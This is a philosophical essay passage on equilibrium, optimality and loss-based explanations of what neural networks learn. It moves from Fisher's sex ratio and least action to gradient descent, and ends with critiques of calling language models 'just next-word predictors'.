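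Sober's main example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average male has twice as many children as the average female. Parents who produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and sons will become more common until the advantage disappears at equal numbers. If raising a son took twice as many resources as raising a daughter, the population would settle at one son for every two daughters. In either case, the starting ratio doesn't affect where the population settles.

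Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal. Michael Strevens argues that they are, because they place the ball's starting point and route within a large class, all of which lead to the bottom. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* also argues that a general causal account should accommodate them. One of its examples explains the temperature of a cup of coffee by the temperature of the office where it has stood for hours. Rice replies that if this limited causal information made the explanation good, adding the ball's actual route should make it better, and often it does not.

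In linear regression with enough varied data, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps will reach the same weights from any start. For deep networks, whether different starts lead to the same outcome depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks learned to add with cosine waves, so an equilibrium explanation of the waves is plausible, but it cannot explain why each network used its particular frequencies.

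Varma and colleagues' experiments provide clearer evidence that the path training takes can affect what a network does. For some dataset sizes, networks that started from a generalising solution remained more accurate on unseen sums than networks that started from random weights. We can't predict what such a network will do without knowing its training history.

Equilibrium explanations also describe where a process ends, but developers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling. Someone who knew only the equilibrium that Wurgaft and colleagues' networks eventually reach would expect them to memorise, and would be wrong about every network whose training stopped while it was still generalising.

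### Least action and gradient descent

Physics has a well-known case in which teleological language is harmless. We can calculate the path of a thrown ball from Newton's law, which uses the force at each moment to give the next small movement. We can also use the principle of least action, which compares whole paths between a fixed start and a fixed end. The action of a path is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time. On the actual path the action is stationary, which means that very small changes to the path leave it almost unchanged. Despite the principle's name, the action is not always a minimum. The principle can seem teleological because it uses the end of the path to work out the movements that lead there.

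A path with three points shows why it does not. Let the ball be at x₀, x₁ and x₂ at times separated by Δt, with x₀ and x₂ fixed. If m is the ball's mass and V its potential energy, the action is approximately

Δt × [½m((x₁ − x₀)/Δt)² + ½m((x₂ − x₁)/Δt)² − V(x₁)]

Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives

m × (x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀)/Δt² = −V′(x₁)

The left side is mass times acceleration and the right side is the force, so this is Newton's law. It also gives a planet's next position from its current and previous ones, which is why Liu and colleagues chose a context length of two. Because the two principles are equivalent, physicists can use whichever is more convenient without attributing a goal to the ball.

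A single step of gradient descent has a similar double description. The usual rule is to change the weights by −η × gradient. Equivalently, the step is the change that minimises

gradient × change + (size of change)²/(2η)

So each step is optimal, but only by a standard that refers to the slope at the current weights. No such equivalence holds for the end of training. Consider a network with a single weight, w, and the loss

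(w² − 1)² + 0.1(w + 1)²

The lowest loss is zero, at w = −1, and another dip is near w = 0.95, where the loss is about 0.39. With small steps, gradient descent reaches −1 if it starts at −2 but stops near 0.95 if it starts at 2, and it follows its rule exactly in both cases. We can derive the ball's path from the principle of least action, but we can't derive the trained weights from the lowest possible loss without evidence that training reaches it. In Varma and colleagues' runs on small datasets, training from random weights did not reach it.

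### Optimality models without causes

Rice argues that optimality models can explain even though they describe no actual causes accurately. Models like Fisher's typically assume an infinite population, random mating and equal resources for every parent, none of which is true. These false assumptions are often essential. In a finite population, for example, chance affects who reproduces, so the equal sex ratio no longer strictly follows.

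He also doubts that the trade-offs in these models are causes. A dung fly that copulates for ten more minutes has ten fewer for everything else, and it is hard to imagine an intervention that would change only that trade-off. In his view, the models explain by showing how the outcome depends on the constraints and that many different causal histories would have led to it. Cao and Yamins' argument that a hard task leaves few possible solutions works in a similar way.

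Morwani and colleagues' theorem about modular addition fits Rice's account well. It describes the limit as the weight penalty goes to zero, which no real training run reaches, and it does not trace the steps of gradient descent. Yet it shows how the cosine waves depend on the task, the activation function and the norm. The theorem fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that a mechanistic explanation follow the causes step by step, but it may still be a good explanation if Rice is right.

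Rice thinks that to explain something by its optimality, a modeller must show that it is optimal and also give a reason to expect the optimum, such as the assumption that selection outweighs chance. Loss-based explanations are usually weak on the second requirement. Morwani and colleagues' theorem, for instance, does not include such a reason.

Rice calls optimality explanations non-causal partly because biologists can hardly alter one trade-off in an evolving population and leave the rest alone. That reason also applies poorly to neural networks, since an engineer can double the weight penalty by editing one number. If the network then learns something different, the penalty was a cause of what it learned. A loss-based explanation can therefore be causal when experimenters vary the objective, and non-causal in Rice's sense when someone derives what the best network must be like. It is only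 descriptive when we know that a network's outputs resemble those of some ideal predictor but have no evidence that training on a different objective would have changed them.

### "Just next-word predictors"

People often say that language models are "just next-word predictors". They use the training objective to say what a model really does, and often to suggest that it can't do much else. Some people describe the models this way without wanting to play down their abilities. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about language models but finds it noteworthy that such prediction is enough to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems.

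Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it is wrong to call language models "just" word predictors. The most basic description would be that the models crunch numbers. They say we can describe the models as predictors because developers optimised the number crunching for predicting words. But developers then train most models further, to answer questions or give advice, so by the same reasoning the models are more than predictors.

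Grzankowski and colleagues compare two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the manufacturer has changed the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues count it as a water displacer that happens to lubricate well. Language models with further training are like Play-Doh. This is the selection-history account of function again. It also implies, though they do not draw this conclusion, that a base model people use to answer questions would be like WD-40, because it has had no further training for that use.

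Their other argument covers base models too. Evolution can't be explained entirely from the point of view of genes, as some biologists once hoped, because genes have to work together in a genome and organisms need more than genes to develop. Similarly, a model writes one word at a time, but it can do this well only because it has learned how words relate across sentences and paragraphs. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict words, so prediction alone can't explain why the baseball model is bad at describing how to whisk an egg.

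That is true, but a loss-based explanation relies on the training data as well as on prediction, and the obvious explanation is that the baseball model saw few recipes. The example counts against the slogan but not against the kind of explanation that McCoy and colleagues defend.

In the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner use the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system lacks some ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A piano can be described as a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it can still produce harmony. The inference needs evidence that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the ability. They add that a model's architecture, objective, size and data are often not enough to settle what it can do, and that researchers also need evidence about its behaviour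 and internal workings.

Their point applies equally to enthusiasts, who can't infer understanding from a low loss, but not to McCoy and colleagues' explanation, which predicts only that some messages will be harder than others.

Training a model to predict single words also favours getting longer passages right, although the slogan can suggest otherwise. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if some test can distinguish a model's passages from real ones, the model's next-word loss can be lowered. Suppose a test accepts 60% of real passages but only 50% of the model's. We could make every accepted passage more probable and every rejected one less probable, until the test accepted 60% of the model's passages too. This would lower the average loss by about 0.02 nats per passage. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore pass the test, as long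 as the network could represent the adjusted probabilities. The argument uses only the loss, not the training path or the mechanism.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats the claim that these models are "just next-token predictors" as a partly true misconception, and recommends describing the whole system that people use, including its tools. When a program carries out the commands a model writes and returns the results, the model chooses actions by predicting the next word. GeneGPT, which gives the language model Codex access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Codex's training loss does not measure what is in those databases.
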